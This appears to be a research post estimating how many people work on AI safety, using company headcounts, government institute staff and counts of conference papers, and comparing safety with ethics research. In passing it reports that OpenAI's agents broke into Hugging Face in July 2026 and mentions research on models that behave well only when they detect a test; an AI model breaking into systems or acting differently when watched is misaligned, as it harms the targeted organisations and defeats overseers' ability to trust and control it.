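Other countries have followed the British example. According to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026), ten of them have similar bodies. The Star's list includes Canada, France, India, Japan and Singapore, and McAleese lists no institute in any of these five. If each had ten people, they would add 50 FTEs. Including them and the growth of the British institute would raise government staff on a list like his from about 135 (Britain, the United States and the European AI Office) to well over 200.

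### Is capability work growing faster?

A commenter on the 2025 count estimated that capability work was growing by 30% to 40% a year, compared with 21% for technical safety staff. The commenter said that OpenAI had grown from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000, that Anthropic and DeepMind had more than tripled, and that the number of machine-learning papers had roughly doubled every two years. If the estimate is right, safety researchers are becoming a smaller share of AI researchers even as their number grows.

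How much this matters depends on the rate for safety. Suppose there are 100 capability workers for each safety worker today. After five years the number would be:

| Growth of safety staff | Capability grows 30% a year | Capability grows 40% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 21% a year | 143 | 207 |
| 26% a year | 117 | 169 |
| 35% a year | 83 | 120 |

If safety staff grow by 21% a year and capability work by 40%, the ratio doubles. But 21% is probably too low, because it comes from the curve with too many people in its early years. Growth between McAleese's two rounded totals for technical staff was 26% a year, and at that rate the ratio worsens by between a sixth and two thirds. If the reader who remembered 30 people in 2015 was right, safety staff grew by 35% a year over the decade, about as fast as the commenter estimated for capability work.

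The growth rate for capability work is no more certain. Company headcounts include sales and support staff, and OpenAI's tenfold rise is far above 40% a year. Papers doubling every two years implies growth of 41% a year, but that covers all of machine learning, including safety, and each person may be writing more papers. Counting workers repeatedly would be better. *Identifying the AI Development Workforce* describes how CSET counts AI development workers in the United States. If CSET uses the same method each year, it will produce a growth rate for those workers, but nobody yet counts safety researchers in the same way.

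## Safety staff inside the AI companies

In March 2026, Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson counted about 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. That is 3.4% of the more than 11,000 people the four companies employ. Her count is taken here from Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of her column.

Olson called this "a rough estimate", and Mentat notes that she did not disclose her method or define a safety role. She seems to have used "safety" to mean more than preventing catastrophes, because her column opens with AI's errors, the lack of real-world testing and "toxic side effects on mental health".

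The people Olson described would fit on one transatlantic flight, but Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026) extended the claim to the whole field. McAleese's 1,100 people would need at least three large aircraft, and most of them work outside these four companies.

Individual companies also differ widely from the average. Mentat puts OpenAI at about 200 safety staff and xAI at two or three, which leaves about 170 for Anthropic and DeepMind together. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee of OpenAI's board, also gave a figure of about 200 for OpenAI in May 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit against the company, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle over OpenAI*. Olson may have got her number from the company too, in which case the two figures would not be independent.

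### Two hundred people or fifteen

McAleese's September 2025 list has 15 people at OpenAI. The teams that Kolter described in court explain the thirteenfold difference better than the company's growth since then, which has been far too small to account for it.

| Group at OpenAI | What it does | Does the work aim to prevent a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety systems | Guardrails and evaluations | Partly: a filter against bioweapon recipes does, a filter against insults does not |
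| Preparedness | OpenAI's framework for severe risks | Yes |
| Alignment | Helps train models to "align with human values" | Disputed, since the same training improves the product |
| Model policy | The model spec, which sets out how models should behave | Mostly not |
| Other teams | Investigations | Only where the misuse is severe |

(The right-hand column applies the narrow definition of AI safety. Kolter did not sort the teams this way.)

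The 200 are roughly everyone whose job is to stop OpenAI's models from doing harm, and the 15 are closer to the number who research how to align them. Either figure is defensible as long as readers know which jobs it covers. As a count of people working to prevent a catastrophe, 200 is too high, and 15 is probably too low because everyone on the preparedness team would also belong in it. Neither figure clearly includes the security engineers who protect models from theft, although a stolen model could do great damage.

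Earlier accounts of OpenAI's staffing also give reason to expect few alignment researchers. When McAleese published *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* in 2022, a reader doubted that even ten people at OpenAI worked fully on long-term risks. The reply conceded that far more people there worked on near-term problems. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported a former researcher's estimate that nearly half of the company's AGI safety staff had left by August 2024.

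OpenAI closed two safety teams that year. The superalignment team had worked on controlling AI far more capable than people, and the AGI readiness team had studied whether the company and the world were prepared for such systems. Kolter told the court that other teams were now doing some of that research.

The disagreement matters less for the size of the whole field than a factor of thirteen suggests. McAleese's total of 1,100 includes 85 technical people at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind combined. Replacing those 85 with all 373 of Olson's people would raise the total by fewer than 300, and replacing them with half of Olson's people would raise it by about 100. Full-time safety staff at the big companies therefore can't bring the total to "a few thousand". Adding people who spend part of their week on safety might, but Olson didn't count them either.

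### What to divide by

Olson's 11,000 employees include salespeople, lawyers and recruiters. *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future* found that about 40% of the open roles at both OpenAI and Anthropic were in sales and related customer work. A ratio of safety to capability staff should exclude these people, which changes the result a lot.

OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in March 2026 and planned to have 8,000 by the end of the year, according to Intelligibberish. The last two rows of this table are based on guesses about how those 4,500 employees are divided.

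| Compared with | Number | Share if 200 work on safety | Share if 15 do |
|---|---|---|---|
| All staff planned for the end of 2026 | 8,000 | 2.5% | 0.2% |
| All staff in March 2026 | 4,500 | 4.4% | 0.3% |
| Technical staff, if they are half | 2,250 | 9% | 0.7% |
| Researchers, if they are a fifth | 900 | 22% | 1.7% |

The fairer comparisons for OpenAI are its 200 safety staff with all current staff (4.4%) and its 15 alignment researchers with all researchers (1.7%, or about one for every 59 others). Comparing unlike groups can make the share look as low as 0.2% or as high as 22%. The low figure is last year's alignment researchers as a share of next year's total staff, including salespeople. The high one counts everyone who writes policies or investigates abuse as a researcher.

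Even total headcount is uncertain. Intelligibberish put Anthropic's headcount at approximately 1,500 in March 2026, while Mentat's *The first frontier lab files* put it at roughly 5,000 in June. Anthropic is very unlikely to have more than tripled in size in three months. If Olson used the lower figure and the higher one was already right, the four companies had about 14,500 employees, and 373 people would be 2.6% of them. But in that case, the count of 373 probably also omits some of Anthropic's safety staff.

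The companies have grown quickly. Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* reported in 2023 that OpenAI had grown from 375 employees in February to 770, and Anthropic from 85 to 300 in the same year. Since then, OpenAI has grown about sixfold and Anthropic, on the higher figure, about seventeenfold.

It is hard to say whether safety staff have grown as fast as total staff. By McAleese's figures, OpenAI had ten safety staff in 2022, equal to 2.7% of its total staff in February 2023, and 15 in 2025, about 0.5% of the roughly 3,000 staff it had by then. But if he missed 65 people who met his definition in 2025, the share did not fall. He could well have missed that many, since OpenAI now says it has 200 safety staff.

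If anything, job advertisements suggest that safety staff will become a larger share of OpenAI's workforce. *What frontier AI labs are actually building*, an analysis of more than 3,000 openings collected by May 2026, lists 58 roles in trust and safety at OpenAI and 195 in sales and marketing. Sales and marketing makes up 29% of OpenAI's openings, which implies a total of about 670. Trust and safety therefore accounts for nearly 9% of openings, about twice its 4.4% share of current staff. If OpenAI hired 3,500 more people in those proportions, it would end the year with about 500 safety staff out of 8,000, or 6%. If it hired none for safety, the share would fall to 2.5%.

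This is weak evidence, because companies don't fill every role they advertise, and "trust and safety" usually means dealing with fraud, abuse and harmful content. The analysis dismisses these jobs, without support, as a compliance requirement for government contracts. Still, the advertisements don't support Mentat's picture of a company that adds capability staff but not safety staff.

### One to 300

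The 2023 essay *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* bases its ratio of 1 to 300 on a total of 100,000 capability researchers, not on company staff lists. That total matches Todd's 2022 estimate, so it includes nearly everyone who does machine learning research, most of whom have never trained a frontier model.

Using McAleese's 604 technical safety staff for 2025, the ratio depends almost entirely on who counts as a capability worker:

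- Against CSET's 519,000 AI development workers in the United States, it is about 1 to 860.
- Against the 100,000 of the 2023 essay, it is about 1 to 165.
- Against the researchers at Olson's four companies, it is about 1 to 4, if they make up a fifth of the staff there.

The last figure overstates safety's share, because it counts safety researchers everywhere but leaves out capability researchers at Meta, in China and at universities. Counting both groups only inside the companies gives a ratio of about 1 to 25, based on McAleese's count of 85 people working on safety and some 2,100 other researchers. This ratio is the most relevant of these to whether safety research can keep pace with the people who build frontier models, but it depends on a guess about how many employees are researchers and on McAleese's low count for OpenAI.

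### Work that makes models both safer and more useful

Whether people who train models to follow instructions count as safety staff can affect the estimate more than any counting error. If 500 people at the four companies did this work and Olson had left them all out, adding them would raise the safety share from 3.4% to 7.9%.

The case for including them is that following instructions is part of the alignment problem, and safety researchers did much of the early work on the methods. But 80,000 Hours concedes that the market might pay for such training anyway, which is a reason to leave them out.

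*Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs* takes the second argument much further. It argues that methods for aligning and inspecting models help engineers turn them into products, and that research on dangerous capabilities can give colleagues ideas for building new ones. It also argues that general methods for containing models never catch up, because other engineers keep making the models more complex and connecting them to more of the outside world. If this is right, some of the people counted as working on safety should instead be counted as adding to the problem.

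The essay identifies a real effect, but usefulness to a company is a poor reason to exclude work from a safety count. Interpretability tools can help engineers find faults in a product, and a company has commercial reasons not to sell a model that helps someone make a bioweapon. Excluding everything of commercial value would leave hardly anyone in the count and would remove people whose work plainly lowers the chance of a disaster.

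A narrower test counts work as safety only if the company wouldn't pay for it when it cared only about customers' satisfaction with today's product. This excludes routine instruction training but includes research on models that behave well only when they detect signs of a test, since few customers would notice that problem.

But the boundary moves over time. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, preventing break-ins became an obvious commercial concern for OpenAI as well as a safety concern, but the work was no less important for safety. A count based on this test would gradually lose people who had not changed jobs. Reporting instruction training on a separate line would avoid this, and would let readers who disagree about whether to count it calculate both ratios.

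### Team closures and departures in 2026

Several changes at OpenAI in 2026 drew attention but did not much change the number of safety staff. In February it closed its seven-person Mission Alignment team after 16 months. Intelligibberish says the company reassigned the staff and made the team's former leader, Josh Achiam, its "chief futurist". Even if all seven stopped working on safety, OpenAI would have lost only 3.5% of its 200 safety staff. Also in February, the company hired a new head of preparedness from Anthropic, according to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*.

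In July, Chen (2026) wrote in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* that one executive would take over both research and safety at OpenAI. A month later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

If the Financial Times is right and the team's members moved to other safety groups, OpenAI might still have about 200 safety staff, but it would have lost a separate group responsible for judging catastrophic risks. A headcount would not show that loss or the change to having one executive run both research and safety. That executive may settle disagreements between the two faster, but also has to weigh a delay against results they are responsible for.

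Resignations are just as hard to interpret. At least four senior people left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI within about a week in February, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026). One was Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic and warned in a resignation letter that "the world is in peril".

The most widely read resignation came from someone outside the safety teams. Jacob Coxon had worked for three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, at OpenAI and then Anthropic. *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026) reports that Coxon's post about leaving Anthropic in September drew 159 million views. Because Coxon did capability research, the departure very slightly raised the share of Anthropic's staff who work on safety.

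Researchers told NPR that month that the leading companies were too focused on the race for capability while safety fell behind (Huo, 2026, *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried*). More people left OpenAI's safety staff in the autumn. David Robinson, who had led its transparency work, quit and argued in The Atlantic that AI companies should run like nuclear plants (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

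OpenAI also fired several safety researchers over what it called a breach of trust. The researchers said the firings would make safety staff afraid to raise concerns, and the company defended its decision, as CBS News reported in *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). Outsiders can't easily judge whether the firings were justified. But if they do make staff afraid to speak up, a headcount will overstate what the remaining safety staff contribute, since part of their job is to report bad news.

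### New teams and outside assessors

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported that month in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month after that deadline. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI already have safety staff, so they could form the required teams largely by renaming or regrouping existing ones. The commitment could matter more at SpaceX, which owns xAI, if xAI really had only two or three safety staff in the spring. Anyone counting safety staff in early 2027 should check whether the members of any new team are new hires.

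Outside assessors now also work inside two of the companies. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had access similar to that of employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in METR's reports but cannot veto the reports. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a reading of the company's prospectus, concluded that Anthropic would embed evaluators on its own but wanted the whole industry to join in before it slowed development.

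OpenAI followed in November with embedded assessments by METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* says the assessors will examine alignment, safeguards and monitoring, and sets out rules for on-site work, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest and disputes. The assessors publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

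These arrangements add few people. The four organisations had 94 full-time equivalents between them on McAleese's 2025 list, and only some of their staff will work inside OpenAI or Anthropic. These staff have an advantage over employees because the company can't fire them for an unwelcome finding, although it could end the arrangement. A worldwide headcount should include them only under their own organisations, to avoid counting them twice.

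## The share of machine-learning papers about safety

Counting conference papers is the most practical way to find safety work done outside the dedicated organisations. Lists of safety organisations and company staff figures miss, for example, a doctoral student who studies attacks on language models at a university with no safety centre. The student's papers can still be found in conference proceedings, where machine-learning researchers mainly publish. These proceedings are public and list every author, and the papers can be sorted by the same rules each year.

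*The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, an early essay built on chains of rough guesses, argued that academics in neighbouring fields contribute at least as much to AI safety, to within an order of magnitude, as the people whom effective altruism supports. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, searched publication databases and found strong growth in safety research since 2015, with interpretability contributing most. Estimating the number of researchers from the number of papers requires several assumptions, because a paper can take one person a year or ten people a month.

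### Nine papers in 2019, 999 in 2026

The AI Safety Research Tracker, a public dataset from 2026, covers 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences. A language model sorted the papers by title and abstract into four classes: safety, reliability and explainability, ethics, and general capabilities. The safety class is fairly narrow because it is meant for work on frontier models and misalignment.

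| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (ICLR and ICML only) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

If NeurIPS accepts as many papers in 2026 as it did in 2025, and the same share of them concern safety, the full-year total will be about 1,440.

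Silva and Oduro got very similar results from ten conferences. They put the safety share at 1.5% in 2023, 4.0% in 2024 and 6.4% in 2025. The agreement is reassuring, but both projects used DeepSeek models and nearly the same four classes, so they could easily share mistakes.

Four subjects make up 73% of the Tracker's safety papers: interpretability (657), alignment training (457), adversarial robustness (298) and red-teaming, or attacking a model to find its weaknesses (286). Leaving out alignment training, which companies might pay for anyway, would remove a fifth of the papers.

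Some subjects that feature heavily in arguments about catastrophe hardly appear. In eight years the three conferences accepted nine papers on control (keeping a possibly misaligned model from doing damage), five on model organisms (models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave) and three on biological risk. Scheming and deception had 34 papers, and dangerous-capability evaluations had 55. Some people do work on these subjects, however. Redwood Research alone had ten people working on control in McAleese's 2025 list.

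The number of safety papers grew 15-fold between 2022 and 2025, while McAleese's count of technical staff only doubled. Some of the difference must come from new people at universities, but some probably comes from researchers whose work barely changed. Silva and Oduro count attacks on image classifiers as reliability research but attacks on language models as safety research, so someone who moved from the first to the second in 2023, as much of the field did, became a safety researcher without having to learn new skills.

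### Why a broader definition gave a smaller share

The other long series comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of CSET. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* put the number of AI safety articles published from 2018 to 2023 at about 45,000, or about 2% of all AI research. The annual number roughly quadrupled over that period.

ETO defines AI safety as research on making AI systems "effectively perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects" in real use. This includes alignment, robustness, explainability, bias, testing and how people and AI systems work together. The definition is broader than the Tracker's in some ways, but public policy research is less likely to qualify. An article on how widespread AI might destabilise governments would not count, because the effect is too indirect.

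ETO's broad definition should produce a larger share than the Tracker's, and over similar years it does. From 2019 to 2023, 215 of the Tracker's 22,661 papers were about safety, or 0.9%, compared with ETO's 2%. The Tracker's 8.3% is higher only because it is for 2026, after safety had become a popular subject, while ETO's 2% is an average over years before that.

The two projects also divide by very different totals. If 45,000 articles are 2% of AI research, ETO's collection holds more than two million AI articles, roughly a hundred times as many as the three conferences accepted. Many of ETO's articles apply AI to medicine, engineering or finance, where few authors have reason to study safety. The 2% is a reasonable estimate of the share of the world's AI research that concerns dependable behaviour, but the conference share is more useful for comparing safety research with research that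 advances the state of the art.

The way ETO built its classifier also leaves room for error, and ETO calls its numbers estimates. CSET staff labelled a sample of articles by hand, and ETO wrote simple rules, many based on keywords, to imitate their judgement. It kept the rules that were right at least 74% of the time, used them to label a much larger set of articles, and trained a model on those labels.

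### The split by country

ETO's latest figures, for 2019 to 2024, imply a total of about 56,000 articles. An article with authors in two countries counts for both.

| Country | Articles | Share of all | Growth, 2019 to 2024 | Share of the most-cited tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 21% | 66% | 30% |
| China | 6,772 | 12% | 365% | 16% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 5% | 139% | 5% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 4% | 119% | 6% |
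| India | 2,327 | 4% | 1,481% | 2% |
| Canada | 1,486 | 3% | 137% | 4% |

In the previous edition, which covered 2018 to 2023, the American share was 30%. Most of the nine-point fall can't be real. Thirty per cent of 45,000 is 13,500 articles, more than the United States has in the newer edition, even though American output was growing and the newer edition replaces 2018 with 2024. ETO must have changed its data or its classification, or more articles now lack a recorded affiliation. ETO's *Documentation* explains that articles without one count towards the world total but may not count for any country.

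That problem has less effect on the ratio between two countries. China had 40% as many articles as the United States in the older edition and 57% in the newer one. About 14% of each country's articles are among the most cited, so the United States has more highly cited articles because it publishes more overall. China's true total is higher than the table shows, because ETO counts only articles with an English title or abstract.

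The only Chinese group on McAleese's technical list accounts for under 2% of its full-time equivalents, whereas China accounts for 12% of ETO's articles. ETO's definition is much too broad to show how many Chinese researchers work on catastrophic risk, and the Tracker records organisations instead of countries. But the gap suggests that McAleese's list misses many people in China.

### Papers from outside the safety organisations

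The Tracker's most useful finding for headcounts is which organisations are connected to safety papers. Its creators searched each paper's first page and acknowledgements for names from a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. A language model then checked whether each match was an affiliation, an acknowledgement or a passing mention.

Of the 954 safety papers from 2026 with retrievable text, 150 (16%) were connected to a tracked organisation or funder. In 2019, five of nine were. Nine papers are too few to show a trend, but the later data also show a decline. About 600 of the roughly 2,300 papers in the whole dataset had such a connection, including about a third of those from before 2026. The share in 2026 was therefore roughly half the earlier share, even though the organisations publish more every year. Papers with no tracked connection account for about 85% of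 the growth in the number of safety papers since 2019.

The search misses an estimated 10% of affiliations, but including them would raise the 2026 share only to about 17%. The mismatch between the Tracker's list and McAleese's is a more serious problem. McAleese counted sixteen academic groups, and a paper from one of them might have no connection that the Tracker looks for. The Tracker also counts funders. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, appears in the acknowledgements of 120 papers, and some of their authors will be university researchers whom McAleese never listed.

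Most people who write a safety paper don't seem to make a career of it. Roytburg and Miller found 9,634 authors whose conference papers from 2020 to 2025 were purely about safety, and only 1,233 of them, or 13%, had written more than one. This somewhat understates how many stay, because authors with several papers are more likely to have also touched on ethics, which excludes them from the count.

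High turnover is normal in computer science. Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) found in *Behind the Paper Explosion* that more than half of the authors who posted computer-science preprints on arXiv in 2021 posted none in 2025. About two thirds of the authors active in 2025 first posted there after 2021, though most newcomers to the site had published elsewhere. A safety author who appears once may be a student who left research, an established researcher trying out a subject, or a specialist whose other papers were rejected.

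### From papers to people

A rough conversion shows how much depends on such details. The number of FTEs behind a year's papers is

FTEs = *P* × *a* ÷ *r* × *t*

where *P* is the number of safety papers, *a* the average number of authors per paper, *r* the average number of safety papers each author wrote that year, and *t* the share of the year an author spent on safety. The calculation below is hypothetical. Only the number of papers comes from a count of safety research.

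| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety papers in 2025 (*P*) | 744 | 744 | 744 |
| Authors per paper (*a*) | 4 | 4.75 | 7 |
| Safety papers per author (*r*) | 1.6 | 1.25 | 1.1 |
| Different authors | 1,860 | 2,830 | 4,730 |
| Share of the year on safety (*t*) | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| **FTEs** | **190** | **710** | **2,400** |

The middle value for authors per paper is the average that Li and colleagues found for computer-science preprints from 2023 to 2025. Safety papers may have more. *What holds AI safety together?*, a study by social science doctoral students, covers 200 hand-picked, well-known safety papers with 1,815 different authors, or about nine per paper even with each author counted only once. Famous papers from large companies can have dozens of authors, so nine is probably too high for an ordinary conference paper. The number of authors per NeurIPS paper roughly tripled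 between 1987 and 2024, according to *Machine Learning Research Has Outpaced Its Communication Norms and NeurIPS Should Act* (2026).

The estimate depends most on time, *t*. With the other inputs held at their middle values, increasing *t* from 10% to 50% raises it from 280 to 1,410 FTEs. Changing the number of authors per paper moves it only from 600 to 1,040, and changing the repeat rate moves it from 550 to 800.

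The middle value of 25% has some basis. The average author in Li and colleagues' data appears on 2.36 papers of all kinds a year, so 1.25 safety papers would be about half of that author's output. If half of the working year goes into research that leads to papers, and the rest into teaching, courses or product work, safety takes up about a quarter of the year.

On that reasoning, the number of repeat authors doesn't affect the estimate. If each author wrote twice as many safety papers, there would be half as many authors, but each would spend twice as much time on safety. The estimate is then 744 × 4.75 × 0.5 ÷ 2.36, or about 750 FTEs. It still depends mainly on a guess about how much of the year goes into papers, and on the assumption that safety authors resemble other computer scientists.

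Most of these people would add to McAleese's total of 1,100. If four fifths of the work came from people he did not list, the field in 2025 would have had about 1,250 FTEs under the low assumptions, 1,700 under the middle ones and 3,000 under the high ones. The middle result is at the top of the 1,500 to 1,700 range estimated from organisations' founding dates.

Those three conferences publish only part of the work, though. Silva and Oduro's ten conferences had 1,282 safety papers in 2025. Under the middle assumptions, these papers represent about 1,200 FTEs and bring the total to 2,100, so the lower end of "a few thousand" looks quite reasonable. If the typical author spends a tenth of the year on safety, the total is just under 1,500.

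Paper counts for 2025 probably reflect the number of researchers better than later counts will. Dividing credit for each paper equally among its authors, Li and colleagues attribute about 99% of the growth in computer-science preprints from 2022 to 2025 to an increase in the number of authors. The number of papers has since jumped. ICLR reviewed 18,791 papers for its 2026 conference and 40,458 for 2027, according to *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (2026), whereas the trend from 2023 to 2025 pointed to about 26,400. The number of researchers is very unlikely to have doubled in a year, and an obvious possible explanation is AI tools that speed up writing and experiments. These tools should distort the safety share less than the raw count, as long as they help safety researchers and everyone else about equally.

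### Work that the conferences miss

The training programme MATS leads the Tracker's ranking of organisations, with 48 papers. A commenter on *What holds AI safety together?* said that MATS had contributed to about 185 papers. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the ranking credits each paper to a single organisation, but they suggest that most of the programme's output does not appear in the main proceedings of these three conferences. It goes to workshops, other conferences, preprint servers and forums.

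Juric and colleagues described the same problem in 2020. They wrote that a considerable amount of interesting work appeared only as preprints or in blogs and their comments, and that some organisations, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had decided to keep most of their work private.

Companies have other reasons to publish little, such as protecting trade secrets and avoiding helping attackers. Anthropic's name is on 51 of the Tracker's 2,328 safety papers, compared with 74 for OpenAI and 107 for Google DeepMind, although McAleese counted more safety researchers at Anthropic than at either of the others. An engineer who builds a monitoring system for a company's own models may write no papers, and would then count as zero in any conversion like the one above.

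Classifier errors matter less for the overall trend. The Tracker labelled only nine of 2,701 papers in 2019 as safety papers, so it mislabelled at most 0.3% of ordinary papers that year. At the same rate, about 40 of the 744 papers it labelled as safety papers in 2025 would be mistakes. The rate may have risen, because ordinary papers on language models now use words like "alignment" much more often, but it would have to be many times higher to explain the growth.

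Borderline papers are harder to classify. Silva and Oduro's first screen kept 3,172 candidates, but they then dropped 31% of these because safety was only a side note. A second model's decisions to keep or drop papers at this stage, ethics papers included, matched theirs 85% of the time, which is only moderately better than chance because most candidates pass. The definition of safety can change the count even more. Of 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had classed as safety, only 27% met Silva and Oduro's narrower definition. Most of the others were about reliability or general machine learning.

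The two projects also disagree about which safety topics had the most papers. In the Tracker, adversarial robustness was the largest area from 2020 to 2022. Silva and Oduro put more than half of all safety papers in 2020 under interpretability and related work. Each dataset has about 30 safety papers from that year, so deciding a few borderline papers differently is enough to change the order.

None of these figures measures how much a paper might reduce the risk of a catastrophe. The Tracker scores how central safety is to each paper, but a paper can be entirely about safety and concern a minor fault. Its creators wanted to add a score for relevance to existential risk, but found that language models judged it poorly and that people sometimes disagreed with one another. Subject labels are a poor substitute, because papers outside the labels that seem most relevant may also reduce the risk.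 Those labels are scheming, control, dangerous capabilities and biological risk, which together account for 101 papers, or 4% of the total. But one of the main hopes for interpretability is that it will reveal when a model is deceiving people, and nobody can tell from an abstract which of the 657 interpretability papers will help with that.

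## Research on catastrophic risk and research on present harms

In 2020 there were nine conference papers on AI ethics for every one on AI safety, but by 2025 the numbers were about equal. People who call AI safety neglected often say that far more researchers study the harms AI already causes. The conference papers support this for 2020 but not for 2025.

Silva and Oduro obtained these figures by sorting 69,290 papers that ten conferences accepted from 2020 to 2025. Four of the conferences cover machine learning and three cover language processing. The other three cover the ethics and social effects of AI and account for only 2.5% of the papers.

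| Papers compared | Safety | Ethics | Ethics papers per safety paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, all ten conferences | 34 | 318 | 9.4 |
| 2025, all ten conferences | 1,282 | 1,213 | 0.95 |
| 2025, without the ethics conferences | 1,255 | 836 | 0.67 |
| 2020 to 2025, all ten conferences | 2,182 | 4,226 | 1.9 |

The number of ethics papers nearly quadrupled in five years, growing somewhat faster than the number of papers overall, while the number of safety papers grew 38-fold. About a third of ethics papers appeared at the ethics conferences, compared with 3% of safety papers. Someone who follows only the large general conferences will therefore see more safety research than ethics research.

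### How the papers got their labels

A language model first sorted the papers into nearly the same four classes the AI Safety Research Tracker uses. It had to label unclear cases as ethics or safety, because a second stage would remove papers that mentioned these topics only in passing. The first stage kept 5,202 ethics papers and 3,172 safety papers.

Silva and Oduro had a model from a different family repeat both stages on samples. The two models agreed 98% of the time on whether to keep a paper in the first stage. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was 0.89 for that decision but only 0.46 for the decision to drop side notes. One author then read all 131 labels on which the models differed and agreed with the study's label in 96 cases. In 18 of the 30 disagreements about the first stage, the author judged the study's label wrong,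 always because it had kept a paper that should have been excluded.

Errors like these can't explain a rise from 34 safety papers to 1,282. But safety's lead in 2025 is only 69 papers, so a few dozen borderline decisions could reverse it.

Different definitions could also reverse which field has more papers. Silva and Oduro class most privacy research as ethics, including mathematical methods for training a model without revealing anyone's data. Privacy accounts for almost half of the ethics papers at NeurIPS and ICML. Leaving out privacy and surveillance would reduce the number of ethics papers in 2025 from 1,213 to about 950, well below safety. Silva and Oduro also count any general insight into how models represent information as safety, even if it comes from a toy model. Leaving out interpretability and related work instead would reduce the number of safety papers in 2025 from 1,282 to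 about 870, well below ethics.

Under a wide definition of safety, much of safety research is about present harms. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched titles and abstracts from similar conferences for keywords on topics from hate speech to weapons. They found over 2,000 safety papers in 2025, about 12% of the total, which is close to the share Silva and Oduro found for safety and ethics together. The two largest subjects were information hazards, such as false answers, and discrimination.

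### The 28 papers on catastrophic subjects

The claim that present harms get far more research looks much stronger if safety papers count only when their main subject is a catastrophic danger. Silva and Oduro assigned each safety paper one primary subject. Over six years, 14 papers were mainly about scheming and deception, 11 about dangerous-capability evaluations, two about control and one about biological risk. Together these 28 papers made up 1.3% of safety research, and there were 4,226 ethics papers.

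The 28 papers are a lower limit on research relevant to catastrophe. Another 113 are on scalable oversight, which is about supervising AI systems whose work people can't easily check. Adding those and the papers on monitoring, model organisms and agent foundations brings the total to 199, or 9%. Even allowing for work published outside the main conferences, 199 papers in six years is very few.

Some present harms get even less attention. Chalkidis and Søgaard looked for research on how heavy use of AI affects people's minds, and found ten papers on cognitive and mental health among some 18,000 conference papers from 2025. Over the four years they searched, only two papers dealt with addiction and none with deskilling, the loss of abilities that people stop practising. They suspect that researchers prefer harms that show up in a single piece of text, because those are easier to test for, and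 that companies have little reason to study how to make people use their products less. "Present harms" is therefore a poor category for judging neglectedness, because it includes both fairness, which is a large research field, and AI addiction, which hardly exists as a field, at least at these conferences.

### Harm to people

Only 11% of safety papers mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers, but the coding rules produce much of the gap. An abstract that mentions only catastrophic risk or "harmful content" does not count as mentioning harm to people, so a paper on stopping a model from helping someone build a bioweapon could be counted as not mentioning it. A high share is expected among ethics papers because they are classified as ethics papers for studying harm to people.

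Differences within safety research are more informative, because the same rules apply to all of it. Only 2% of interpretability papers mention harm to people, compared with 22% of red-teaming papers and 46% of auditing papers. The overall share barely changed as the field grew, rising from 10.6% in 2020–2022 to 11.3% in 2023–2025.

The two fields also rely on different evidence:

| Kind of method or evidence | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
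|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | 94% | 69% |
| Analysis of a model's internals | 38% | 2% |
| Studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

Research on dangers that have not happened yet understandably lacks studies with people. That lack is harder to excuse in research on safeguards that hundreds of millions of people already use, because a benchmark can't measure how a filter affects the people who encounter it.

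### Whose harms count as safety

Silva and Oduro collected these figures to find out whether AI safety addresses harm to Black people, and they conclude that it doesn't. They start from the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who argued that modern Western thought treats the white middle-class man as if he were all of humanity. They argue that the usual definition of AI safety does the same, because it counts harm that would reach him as catastrophe and harm that falls mainly on Black people as bias. They also cite Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, who trace much of the safety movement's thinking about intelligence to eugenics.

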